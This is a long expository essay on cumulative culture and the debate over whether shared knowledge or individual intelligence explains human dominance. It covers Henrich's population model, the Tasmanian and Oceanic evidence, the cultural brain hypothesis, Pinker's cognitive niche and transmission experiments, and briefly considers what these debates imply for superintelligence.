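# Cumulative culture, human uniqueness and what they imply about superintelligence

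## What cumulative culture is and what is claimed for it

Cumulative culture is the process by which a population's skills, tools and knowledge improve over generations, because people learn what their predecessors knew and add to it. Many anthropologists, biologists and psychologists think it explains why humans have spread over the whole planet and other apes have not. Writers on artificial intelligence also use the idea, but they disagree about what it implies for machines more intelligent than people.

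An electric toaster is a modest product of cumulative culture. In 2008 the designer Thomas Thwaites bought one for £3.94, took it apart and tried to make a copy by himself from raw materials. The shop's toaster had 404 parts made of at least 36 materials, according to Usborne's *How to make a toaster* (2009). Thwaites's copy had 28 parts and took him nine months. The Victoria and Albert Museum later bought it, and the museum's record of *The Toaster Project* puts his direct spending at £1,187.54. When he connected the toaster to the mains, its heating element melted before the bread was toasted. This took about half a second in Usborne's account and about five seconds in Thwaites's own talk, *How I built a toaster* (2010).

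Even so, he had a lot of help. He copied his first furnace from a woodcut in an early book on metallurgy, using a leaf blower in place of the bellows. When that failed, he finished the iron in a kitchen microwave, following a patent for industrial furnaces. He got his nickel from Canadian coins. BP refused to give him a jug of crude oil, so he melted down scrap plastic for the case. Modern metallurgy textbooks were useless to him because they are written for readers who have a smelting plant. Thwaites remarked that the smaller the scale he wanted to work on, the further back in time he had to go for a method.

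So he lacked both the knowledge and the mines, plants and trained people needed to use it. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, name each kind of dependence. "Cultural ratcheting" is the point past which a person can acquire a skill only from others, and "social ratcheting" is the point past which specialists can no longer make the product without one another. The toaster is past both points. An art project is not a controlled test, and a trained metallurgist with ten years to spare might have made a working toaster, but the metallurgist's training would have come from other people.

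### Learning from others, and building on what they learned

Social learning is learning from what others do or leave behind, rather than finding things out alone. Thwaites's reading in the library was social learning, even though the person who cut the woodcut had been dead for centuries. Many animals also learn socially. *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* likewise defines social learning to include learning from the products of others as well as from being around them.

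Culture is behaviour or knowledge that spreads and persists in a group through social learning. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* lists diet, nest sites, calls and migratory routes among the domains of animal culture. Culture becomes cumulative only when learners keep earlier improvements and add new ones. First names change constantly through social learning, but newer names are not considered better than older ones. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food introduced by experimenters, but the habit then stays the same.

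The psychologist Michael Tomasello called the mechanism behind accumulation the ratchet effect, after the toothed device that lets a wheel turn in only one direction. Someone invents a crude version of a tool or practice, and others adopt it, perhaps without changing it for many generations. Then somebody improves it, and later learners copy the improved version, which becomes the starting point for the next change. Faithful transmission keeps improvements from being lost when their inventors die, as the ratchet's teeth keep the wheel from slipping back.

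It is less clear how faithful the copying must be. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009), in *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, attribute the human ratchet to active teaching, pressure to conform and a habit of copying the process by which a thing is done. Chimpanzees, they argue, mostly copy the product. But Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, points to experiments in which people improved simple tools over successive learners without copying the method, because they could work out from the finished tool how to make it. The ratchet also doesn't always hold, since populations lose skills when they become too small or too isolated to maintain them.

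Judging what the ratchet adds requires knowing what an animal could do without it. Tennie, Call and Tomasello introduced the term "zone of latent solutions" for the behaviours that an individual of a species could invent without another individual to learn from. In their view, chimpanzee traditions all fall within the chimpanzee's zone. Social learning still matters, because an animal that sees a companion using stones on nuts is more likely to try it too. This affects how common the behaviour is, but each animal works out the form of the behaviour for itself.

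Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, illustrate the difference with a variant of the game of telephone. In the usual game, players whisper a sentence down a line and it comes out garbled. In the variant, each player passes on only a tap on the shoulder, and a separate helper then whispers the sentence to the player who was tapped. Every player ends up with nearly the same sentence, so an onlooker would think the players had copied one another very well, although none of them copied a word from another. Similar behaviour across a group is therefore weak evidence that its members copy one another. On this account, humans also have a zone of latent solutions, but they go beyond it because they copy forms and can then alter the copies.

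The boundary of the human zone is hard to find by experiment. Nobody can raise a person without culture to see what they invent, and adult participants have already absorbed decades of it. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) therefore propose replacing the zone with a sliding scale of "learnability", measured by how likely a naive individual is to discover a behaviour or by how long the behaviour takes to learn.

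### The core criteria and the extended ones

Mesoudi and Thornton reviewed the definitions in use because researchers were arguing past each other about whether other animals have cumulative culture. They found four requirements, stated or implied, in all the definitions they listed, and these they call the core criteria:

- (i) a behaviour changes, or a product of behaviour such as a tool, usually because an individual has learned something alone;
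- (ii) other individuals or groups acquire the change by social learning;
- (iii) what they learn improves their performance;
- (iv) the first three repeat, so that one improvement follows another.

The third criterion, improvement, is the hardest to apply because it requires a measure of success. Surviving offspring can serve as that measure for a foraging animal, since getting more food or spending less energy tends to increase their number, but smartphones and quantum physics do not obviously help people have more children. Mesoudi and Thornton therefore also allow for "cultural fitness", meaning success in wealth, status or whatever else people value, though they concede that the concept needs more theoretical work.

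Some definitions include further requirements, and Mesoudi and Thornton list five of these as extended criteria. Functional dependence means that later steps rely on earlier ones, as calculus relies on arithmetic. Diversification occurs when one line of development splits into several, such as the bow and the spear-thrower as ways to launch a projectile. Recombination joins separate lines, and it can be measured in patent records, where the share of inventions that combine two or more earlier patents has risen since 1870. Cultural exaptation is a change of use, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges of a kind first made for castle and cathedral doors. Cultural niche construction occurs when a product creates new problems to solve, as the motor car did by giving manufacturers reason to develop rubber tyres in many ways.

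A tradition that meets only the core criteria can improve for a while and then stop. Homing pigeons are one of just two animal cases that Mesoudi and Thornton accept as meeting all four core criteria. As naive birds replace experienced ones in successive pairs, the route home gets shorter, but it can't get shorter than a straight line. Human technology has no apparent limit of this kind. This is called open-endedness, the capacity of a cultural system to keep producing new kinds of things without reaching a limit. It also means that each generation has more to master before it can add anything. Mesoudi and Thornton suggest that the core criteria tend to make a behaviour easier to learn, or at least no harder, while the extended ones make it harder.

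They also suspect that only the extended criteria explain human ecological success, since some animals meet the core criteria without being ecologically dominant. If they are right, the truth of the sentence "cumulative culture made humans successful, and no other species has it" depends on which criteria define cumulative culture. Under the core criteria, it is probably false that no other species has it. The extended criteria make that part consistent with the evidence they reviewed, but the claim about human success then rests on features that experimenters have hardly studied, because it is hard to design a laboratory task in which people can recombine and repurpose things freely.

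### Two senses of "intelligence"

A physics student today can solve problems that defeated Newton, but very likely has less individual intelligence, meaning the problem-solving ability of a single mind apart from the knowledge and tools it has inherited. People also call a person or a whole society intelligent for what they can achieve with that inheritance, and in this sense the student far exceeds Newton.

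In 1996 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, compared the !Kung San of the Kalahari desert with the Inuit of the Arctic tundra. As Mesoudi and Thornton quote them, the same human brain allows both peoples to live where they do, each with skills that "no single human individual could invent on their own". The difference between the two peoples is the stock of knowledge their children are born into.

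No one person needs to know everything in that stock. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka population in the Congo that collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew all 32. Researchers call a connected population a "collective brain" when they treat the population as what stores, recombines and produces knowledge. Derex calls cumulative culture "smarter than us", which is true in the second sense of intelligence but has no clear meaning in the first.

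A population's achievement need not follow the capacity of its members, as a simulation by Vinicius and colleagues shows. In it, 300 agents in 15 groups combined simple tools into better ones over 150 rounds, and in some runs they passed new tools on to relatives and neighbours. With unlimited memories, the tools reached the third stage of development without passing on and the eighth with it. Limiting each agent's memory to eight tools raised these figures to the fifth stage and, in some populations, the twelfth. Part of this improvement is probably built into the model, in which a full memory always drops its least useful tool, so agents spend more of their time combining advanced ones. Real forgetting is less selective.

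Individual ability and culture are harder to separate in real people, because culture also affects individual minds. Reading and writing are cultural inventions, and Mesoudi and Thornton cite evidence that they raise intelligence. A test of what someone can work out alone therefore partly measures what others have taught them.

Some AI terms have the same ambiguity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition doesn't specify how much of that performance would come from working things out and how much from knowledge learned from others. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving the machines that follow them.

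### The argument in four steps

Those who think that cumulative culture should calm fears about superintelligence reason roughly as follows.

1. Humans dominate other animals.
2. The cause is accumulated shared knowledge, not individual intelligence.
3. No other species has such accumulated knowledge.
4. So greater individual intelligence in a machine would not by itself bring comparable dominance.

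Step 1 is fairly safe if dominance means the range of habitats a species occupies and its power over what happens to other species. Ants may outnumber people, but people have far more control over whether a forest survives.

Most of the scientific dispute is about step 2, and some of it depends on what "cause" means. Suppose a modest gain in individual reasoning first allowed human ancestors to accumulate knowledge. Individual intelligence would then explain shared knowledge, which in turn would explain human dominance. Defenders of step 2 have to say whether this would agree with their claim or refute it. Some evolutionary psychologists go further and attribute human dominance mostly to evolved individual cognition, with culture playing only a minor part.

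Step 3 serves as a check on step 2. If chimpanzees had accumulated knowledge as humans have and were still confined to a few African forests, the accumulation could hardly be what sets humans apart. Step 3 as worded is in dispute, and not only because of pigeons. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, report that bees learned from trained demonstrators to open a two-step puzzle box. A defender can reasonably narrow step 3 to the claim that no other species meets the extended criteria, or that no other species has open-ended cumulative culture, but step 2 must then be narrowed in the same way.

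Step 4 can fail even if steps 1 to 3 are all true. The first three steps concern a difference between humans and other animals, so applying them to a machine requires a further premise, that the machine would have much the same relation to accumulated knowledge as a single animal or person does. A machine might instead start out with most of what humans have written down, and so have the accumulated knowledge as well as the intelligence. Many copies of it might pool what they learn and form a collective brain of their own. Individual intelligence might also matter little over the range that separates apes from people but a great deal above that range, where no animal provides evidence either way.

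Step 4 depends largely on the words "by itself". A mind much faster than Thwaites's might well take years to build a toaster if it had no library, mine or mains electricity. That would confirm step 4 as worded, but it would be little evidence about machines that learn from human writing and work with human tools.

Some writers on AI accept something like steps 1 to 3 but draw the opposite conclusion, that the history of human culture is a reason to expect more from superintelligence. They argue that if humans owe their power to sharing knowledge, then machines that can copy knowledge exactly, and pass it to any number of other machines at once, should benefit more from sharing it than people do.

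## The case that shared knowledge explains human success

Boyd, Richerson, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna have made the fullest case for step 2, the claim that humans owe their dominance to accumulated knowledge. They begin with where people live. Humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich report in *The cultural evolution of technology* that by about 10,000 years ago foragers occupied every land habitat except Antarctica and some remote islands. No other land vertebrate has such a wide range. Genes change too slowly to have adapted the human body to desert, forest and tundra in that time, so people must have adapted mostly by changing what they made and did.

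The Central Inuit of Arctic Canada survived winters of around −25 °C by wearing caribou-skin clothing and living in snow houses that stayed at about 10 °C inside. They had no wood, so they cooked and melted ice over soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. They hunted seals at their breathing holes with harpoons made of several parts, and caught fish in stone weirs with a three-pronged spear. Boyd and colleagues doubt that any one person could work all this out, and they think the same is true of the essential tools of even the simplest foraging societies. In their view, populations rather than individuals invent complex tools.

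A population can do this because its members keep small improvements. In the seventeenth century, Europeans brought to North America an axe with a light, rounded back, which was hard to swing accurately and made a poor hammer. Over at least a century, American blacksmiths fixed both faults by giving it a heavier, flat back. (Researchers disagree about how well people need to understand a tool to improve it.) A century is still fast compared with genetic evolution. Boyd and colleagues cite a comparison of 573 archaeological cases with the fossil record, which found that the dimensions of pots, points and houses changed about fifty times faster per generation than those of jaws, teeth and thigh bones. Not all of these changes were improvements, but they gave people far more variants to choose from.

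Henrich and Muthukrishna argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) that how much a collective brain invents depends on its size, how well its members are connected and how differently they think. A bigger population has more people who might invent something new, and is less likely to lose a rare skill when someone who knows it dies. Diversity helps because most inventions combine things that already exist. Connection helps up to a point, but if everyone quickly copies the best current design, nobody spends years developing a rival that starts out worse. They think this happened to electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908.

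They also point out that calculus, the telephone and natural selection were each discovered or invented by more than one person. The necessary knowledge was already in circulation, so no single genius was indispensable. That seems right, but many thousands of people had access to the same knowledge and only a few put it together. Individual ability may well have determined which people did.

### Explorers without local knowledge

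If people can't invent a way of life alone, capable people should fail in places where they lack local knowledge. Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, was looking for the Northwest Passage in 1846 when ice trapped his two ships at King William Island. Inuit have lived around the island for at least 700 years and consider it rich in game. Franklin's crews had two winters to learn how to live there, but they all died of starvation and scurvy. Just over fifty years later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen also spent two winters on the island and survived. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) attributes Amundsen's survival largely to what he learned from the Netsilik, the local Inuit.

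In Levy's Australian case, people copied a technique but left out a step. In 1861 Aboriginal people gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases look like seeds. The explorers regarded their hosts as inferiors, turned down further help and gathered nardoo for themselves. They ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen Aboriginal people do, but they didn't roast it first. They couldn't tell from the food that they had missed a step. The meals satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

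These stories are famous partly because they end badly, so they may not be typical. Other castaways did better. In 1743 four Russian hunters lost their ship at Svalbard, in the high Arctic, and had little more than an axe, a knife, a kettle and a musket with twelve charges. They made spears and a bow out of driftwood and old iron, and three of them were still alive when a ship found them six years later. But they came from the White Sea coast, where people hunted in the Arctic for a living, so they had plenty of inherited knowledge.

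Franklin's expedition differed from Amundsen's in size as well as in what its members learned from the Inuit. Franklin's party numbered 129, including him, and Amundsen's numbered seven. Land that fed scattered Inuit families might not have fed 129 men in one place, however well they hunted.

The comparison with the Inuit is also uneven. An Inuit hunter of thirty had been learning since childhood, while a sailor had two winters, during which he was cold, hungry and perhaps ill. No expedition lasted long enough to show what a community of newcomers could work out over several generations. The cases therefore support only the claim that two years of effort by intelligent adults was no substitute for inherited skills. They don't show that intelligence mattered little. Chimpanzees put ashore on King William Island would have died sooner than Franklin's men, and the Netsilik could not have taught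 chimpanzees to sew a parka. Levy agrees that human intelligence is necessary for human success, and denies only that it is sufficient.

### Young children and apes on the same tests

A fairer comparison would test minds before culture has taught them much. Herrmann, Call and colleagues came fairly close to this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a tool that would work. The social tests included following a person's gaze, working out what someone was trying to do, and learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

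On the physical tests the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tests the children averaged about 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The gap was widest in learning from a demonstration, which most of the children managed and most of the apes did not.

We would expect this result if evolution had equipped humans mainly to learn from other people. If humans were simply cleverer in general, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. The result also counts against the view that adults' superiority in handling objects is already present in toddlers.

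The study doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees have equal physical intelligence. The children were two and a half, with many years of brain growth ahead, while the apes were all older and some were fully grown. Adult humans would easily outscore apes on the physical tests, partly through maturation and partly through what they had learned, such as counting, and the study can't separate the two. Culture had also already influenced the children, who had spent two and a half years among people who talked to them and showed them things. The tester was always human, which may have made the social tests harder for the apes. The study shows that an advantage in social learning appears early, before any clear advantage in physical reasoning. It doesn't establish how large the later advantage in reasoning is or where it comes from.

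### How numbers could keep a skill alive

Good learners still make mistakes, and a skill that loses a little in each generation will eventually disappear. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models when this happens. Suppose N people are learning to make fishing nets, and a number measures each person's skill. They all try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most do worse than that net-maker, but results vary, and occasionally someone does better through luck or a good idea.

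The copying loss, α, is how far a learner's most likely skill falls below the model's, and β is the spread of the learners' attempts. Henrich assumes that the attempts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average is 0.577β above its peak, and the best of N attempts is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows in three steps.

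1. The best net-maker of the old generation is ahead of that generation's average by β(0.577 + ln N) − 0.577β, which is β ln N.
2. The average learner of the new generation ends up below that net-maker by α − 0.577β.
3. The new average therefore differs from the old one by the lead minus the shortfall:

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A larger population helps because its best member is likely to be further ahead of the average, so everyone has a better person to copy. A large β also helps, because when learners make very different mistakes, at least one learner will probably surpass the master.

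For a skill with α = 7 and β = 1, the average falls by 0.43 a generation with 400 learners (ln N = 5.99) and rises by 1.87 with 4,000 (ln N = 8.29). The two effects balance at about 616 learners. For an easier skill, with α = 3, they balance at about 11, so a shrinking population can keep improving its simple tools while it loses its difficult ones.

The break-even number depends heavily on how well people copy. If the copying loss α is 8 instead of 7, the number rises from 616 to about 1,670, and if α is 6, it drops to about 230. Reducing the loss by one unit has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7. Adding learners has diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in population adds the same 2.3 units per generation. In the model, a small population could therefore make up for its size with better teaching.

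Real learners don't all find the best practitioner, so Henrich lets a fraction p of learning come from the most skilled person and the rest from parents. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by p, which slows change in either direction. The break-even number stays the same unless p is zero, in which case nothing changes. The model generously assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy a parent.

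### Tasmania, Oceania and the laboratory

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, whereas Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks, but no spear-throwers, nets, fish hooks or boomerangs. They wore wallaby skins tied on with scraps, while their neighbours in southern Australia, in a similar climate, wore possum-skin cloaks.

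Tasmanians seem to have lost some skills. They were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago, and none by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had also vanished from the archaeological record by 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, stone tools improved slightly, which fits the model's distinction between easy and difficult skills.

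Henrich starts from a Tasmanian population of about 4,000, excludes children and whichever sex didn't practise a given skill, and estimates that between 800 and 1,000 learners remained. He illustrates his model with a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000. In the model, that fall turns improvement into decline only for skills whose α is between about 7.5 and 8.9 times β. Nobody has measured α and β for bone tools or cloaks, so it isn't known whether they are in that range.

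He has an answer to those who think that the Tasmanians simply stopped doing things that weren't worth the effort. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but harsher climate and hunted similar animals, but they kept bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools. These comparisons make that explanation less likely, but they involve only a few societies, which also differed in many other ways.

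Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of fishing and shore-gathering tools in ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Between these extremes, population and the number of tool kinds were only loosely related. The Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19 kinds, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22. The sample is small, and Hawaii's population is far larger than the rest.

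To isolate the effect of group size, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each player saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which was worth more but easier to get wrong. The players then made their own over a series of rounds, and could see the others' scores and choose whom to learn from. Larger groups kept both skills more often and improved them more, while smaller groups tended to lose the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

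So the mechanism works on real people, even when nobody forces them to copy the best. The experiment can't show how strong the effect is in societies of thousands, where people have years to practise and many chances to recover a skill.

### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues criticized both the model and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Nine researchers, including Henrich, Boyd, Kline and Derex, replied later that year. The two sides disagree about whom people learn from, what the Tasmanians lost and how to measure a population.

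In the critics' simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if learners copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. The critics cite field studies in which people in small societies say they learned mostly from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that learning only from parents is a special case the original paper had already covered, and that any amount of learning from experts restores the link. They argue that people usually learn the basics at home and later update them from someone better. Among the Aka of central Africa, for instance, people told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reported that boys learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. The Aka had also recently adopted the crossbow, which they can't have learned to use from their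 parents, who never had one.

The reply is more convincing on this point. One of the critics, Vaesen, had reached a milder verdict four years earlier. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) concluded that Henrich's model "largely withstands" changes to its assumptions, but that a later model by Powell, Shennan and Thomas, about the spread of more complex tools and art in the Stone Age, failed his tests.

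The critics have a stronger argument about Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. If copying errors had destroyed the hardest skills first, the points should have outlasted the baskets. A defender can answer that the points may have been used to make fitted clothing, which was difficult, and that the two skills were lost together. Henrich and colleagues hint at something like this in a footnote, but they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. Without that evidence, Tasmania is a weak example for the model named after it.

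Vaesen and colleagues see no reason why a population should give up a skill just because it gets worse at it. People whose daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90 might practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses are all or nothing, because a bow without a working string is useless however good the arrows are. Both kinds of loss surely happen, so the equation for average skill can't by itself predict when a tool will disappear.

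The critics also count eight studies that compared societies and tested population size alongside some other possible cause. Only two found the predicted link. One was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. Four of the remaining studies found a link only with environmental risk, such as an unreliable food supply. Fogarty (2017) describes the same split in the wider literature, where theorists tend to favor population as the explanation and statistical studies tend to support the environment.

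Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used local headcounts, while the model concerns everyone who exchanges knowledge. One data set treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, though Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The headcounts are also doubtful. For one Californian group, the main source gives 360 people and another gives 3,900, and the two sources agree on only one of the 15 groups that appear in both.

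This is a good reason to discount the negative results, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If the population that matters is a network of unknown extent, a defender can explain away almost any failure by saying that the group had more or fewer contacts than it seemed to. The Central Inuit, for example, lived in small groups and had very elaborate tools, so they fit the theory only if knowledge travelled widely between groups. It may well have, but that needs independent evidence, as do similar assumptions about cases that seem to support the theory.

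The effect of population also depends on how complexity is defined. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less under the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which Vaesen and colleagues describe as how far a thing's parts depend on one another. The two groups also interpret specialisation differently. Larger societies have more full-time smiths and carpenters, who get more practice, and this alone could make their tools more complex. Henrich and colleagues count specialisation as one way a collective brain grows. That is reasonable, but this mechanism differs from the one in the equation, where a larger population matters because it contains a better master.

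On balance, population size can affect how much a society knows, and it does in laboratory experiments, but it is doubtful whether it explains particular episodes in prehistory. Step 2 does not depend on the answer, because a people might rely entirely on inherited knowledge even if the amount they inherit depends more on climate than on population size.

### Brains that grew in order to learn

Humans have unusually large brains, and anyone who thinks that culture explains human success has to say why. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so natural selection should favour them only if they bring some large benefit. The usual answers are that they helped human ancestors find food or outwit one another.

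Henrich and Muthukrishna defend the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that the main benefit of larger brains was learning. Once a group has useful knowledge, such as how to make a digging tool or which plants are safe to eat, a child who can learn and remember more of it is more likely to survive. Selection then favours larger brains and better learners. Better learners lose less of what their elders knew and can hold more, so the group's knowledge grows. The next generation then has more to gain from learning, which strengthens selection for larger brains and better learners.

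The same process would explain other unusual human traits. A long childhood gives time to learn, and women who live well past their last birth can pass on what they know. Energy needs and the size of the birth canal limited brain growth, but knowledge kept growing, and people eventually divided it among themselves so that no one had to know all of it.

The hypothesis has to explain how the process began. A brain built for learning wastes energy unless there is much worth learning, and there won't be much until somebody can learn well. This may be why so few species have evolved in the same way. The hypothesis also gives individual minds a larger role than slogans about culture suggest. Henrich and Muthukrishna write that human brilliance comes "not from our innate brainpower", but their own hypothesis requires a great increase in brainpower, about 56 billion extra neurons over some two million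 years. They deny only that selection favoured those neurons because they helped individuals to solve problems alone.

The hypothesis is hard to test because neurons that help a child follow a demonstration might also help an adult work out why a trap failed. The results of Herrmann and colleagues fit it, since human children surpassed the apes in learning from others before they did so in other skills. Computer simulations show only that brains and knowledge could have grown together in this way.

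Whatever made human brains large, most of what people can now do came later, and further brain growth doesn't seem to have been the cause. This is a weaker claim, but more recent prehistory supports it more clearly. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* reports no evidence that differences in brain size, brain shape or inborn ability explain where and when human culture changed over the last 50,000 years, a period in which people went from stone tools to space flight.

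## The case that individual minds come first

Even if human brains can't explain the progress of the last 50,000 years, they may explain why people were capable of it and chimpanzees were not. According to the rival to step 2, human ancestors first became better at reasoning, talking and cooperating, and minds with these abilities largely produced the growing stock of knowledge.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

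The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) points out in *The cognitive niche* that, apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved ways to avoid being eaten. Prey run, hide or grow armour, and plants make poisons. Animals usually have to evolve to overcome these defences, for example by becoming faster or better at breaking down poisons. People can invent a trap, or a way to soak the toxins out of a plant, within a lifetime, while the organisms they eat can respond only over many generations. John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche in 1987. It depends on reasoning about causes and on cooperation, so it works in deserts as well as on Arctic ice.

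Pinker thinks that causal reasoning, language and cooperation between non-relatives evolved together because each makes the others more useful. A person who teaches someone else to fish can still fish, so giving advice takes less from the giver than giving away a fish does. That makes advice a good thing to trade, provided that people can talk and are on friendly terms. Human ancestors already walked upright, had grasping hands, lived in groups and probably ate some meat. Pinker thinks these traits gave them more to gain from extra intelligence than other animals had.

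Pinker's main example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö men in the Amazon hunting an armadillo. They lit slow-burning crust from old termite nests at the mouth of its burrow, sealed the other exits where smoke came out, and listened at the ground for movement. After they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard where the knot was, dug there and found the animal. Pinker says the men had inherited some of these methods and improvised others. They couldn't have worked out where this armadillo was from an inherited rule alone, so they must have done some reasoning. But we can't tell from the description whether the man invented the vine trick or had seen his father use it, which is what the two theories disagree about.

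Other evidence for the cognitive niche also fits both theories. Among hunter-gatherers, men eat more than they produce until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32 and stays high until about 45. Pinker concludes that hunting depends on knowledge that takes a long childhood to acquire, and Henrich would agree.

Pinker calls it superfluous to give cultural evolution, or the joint evolution of genes and culture, a primary role in explaining human mental abilities, but he does not deny that knowledge accumulates. He makes large exceptions for ordinary history and for what he calls the commonplace that an animal's own products affect how it evolves. The cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that brains grew because there was more and more to learn, could count as an instance of that commonplace. Pinker also thinks that people had to build up science over history by extending ideas about space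 and force to abstract subjects, much as English speakers do when they say that a meeting "goes" from three o'clock to four.

He proposes a genetic test of his theory, which predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language or social life should show signs of past natural selection. He mentions FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech, and ASPM, whose mutations cause an abnormally small brain. Geneticists who later sampled more varied populations found no sign of recent selection on FOXP2, though selection may have acted on it earlier. Signs of selection on many such genes would count against the view that culture alone, or a single lucky mutation, explains human uniqueness. They wouldn't count against the cultural brain hypothesis, which also predicts selection on these genes because fluent speech helps people teach and learn.

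### Technical reasoning

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, make a narrower claim about tools. They argue that the accumulation of technology originates in "technical reasoning", the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and what objects do to one another, such as what a hard, sharp edge will do to a soft stem. Most accounts of the ratchet begin instead with social skills such as imitation and teaching, which in their view speed up the accumulation but don't start it.

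This is plausible because copying preserves a design but doesn't improve it. Someone who copies a canoe must also decide which features matter, and will copy better with some idea of what each one does. The people who improved simple tools after seeing only the finished product must have relied on such ideas.

Yet people also copy steps that seem to do nothing. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, cite experiments in which humans, unlike chimpanzees, copied a demonstrator who needlessly tapped a box before raking out the reward. This habit is sensible when people can't see how a technique works. Burke and Wills, for example, would have been better off copying every step of the nardoo recipe.

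Critics question how much technical reasoning explains. *Where does the elephant come from?* (2020) objects that Osiurak and Reynaud don't explain how technical reasoning evolved, and that they underrate deliberate teaching. Pain and Brown (2021), in *Mind the gap*, give technical reasoning an important role, but doubt that it is unique to humans or necessary for technology to accumulate.

### A wheel that got faster

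Part of the dispute can be tested, because the two sides disagree about whether a technology can improve while the people who use it don't understand it. Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested this with French university students in 2019. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the experiment.

The students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. Two things determined its speed. The wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets moving sooner when its centre of mass starts above the axle and on the downhill side. Moving weights outwards to shift the centre of mass makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest arrangement is a compromise.

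The experiment had 14 chains of five students, and each student had five tries. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. After their tries, the experimenters showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast.

The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, and the maximum possible was about 154. The average test score barely changed, from 4.6 out of ten to 4.5. Guessing at random among the three answers would give a score of about 3.3, so the first students understood a little and the fifth understood no more than they did.

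In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory for the next one. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, while 32 received one about a single principle and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about one principle did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they mostly tried the kind of wheel the theory recommended.

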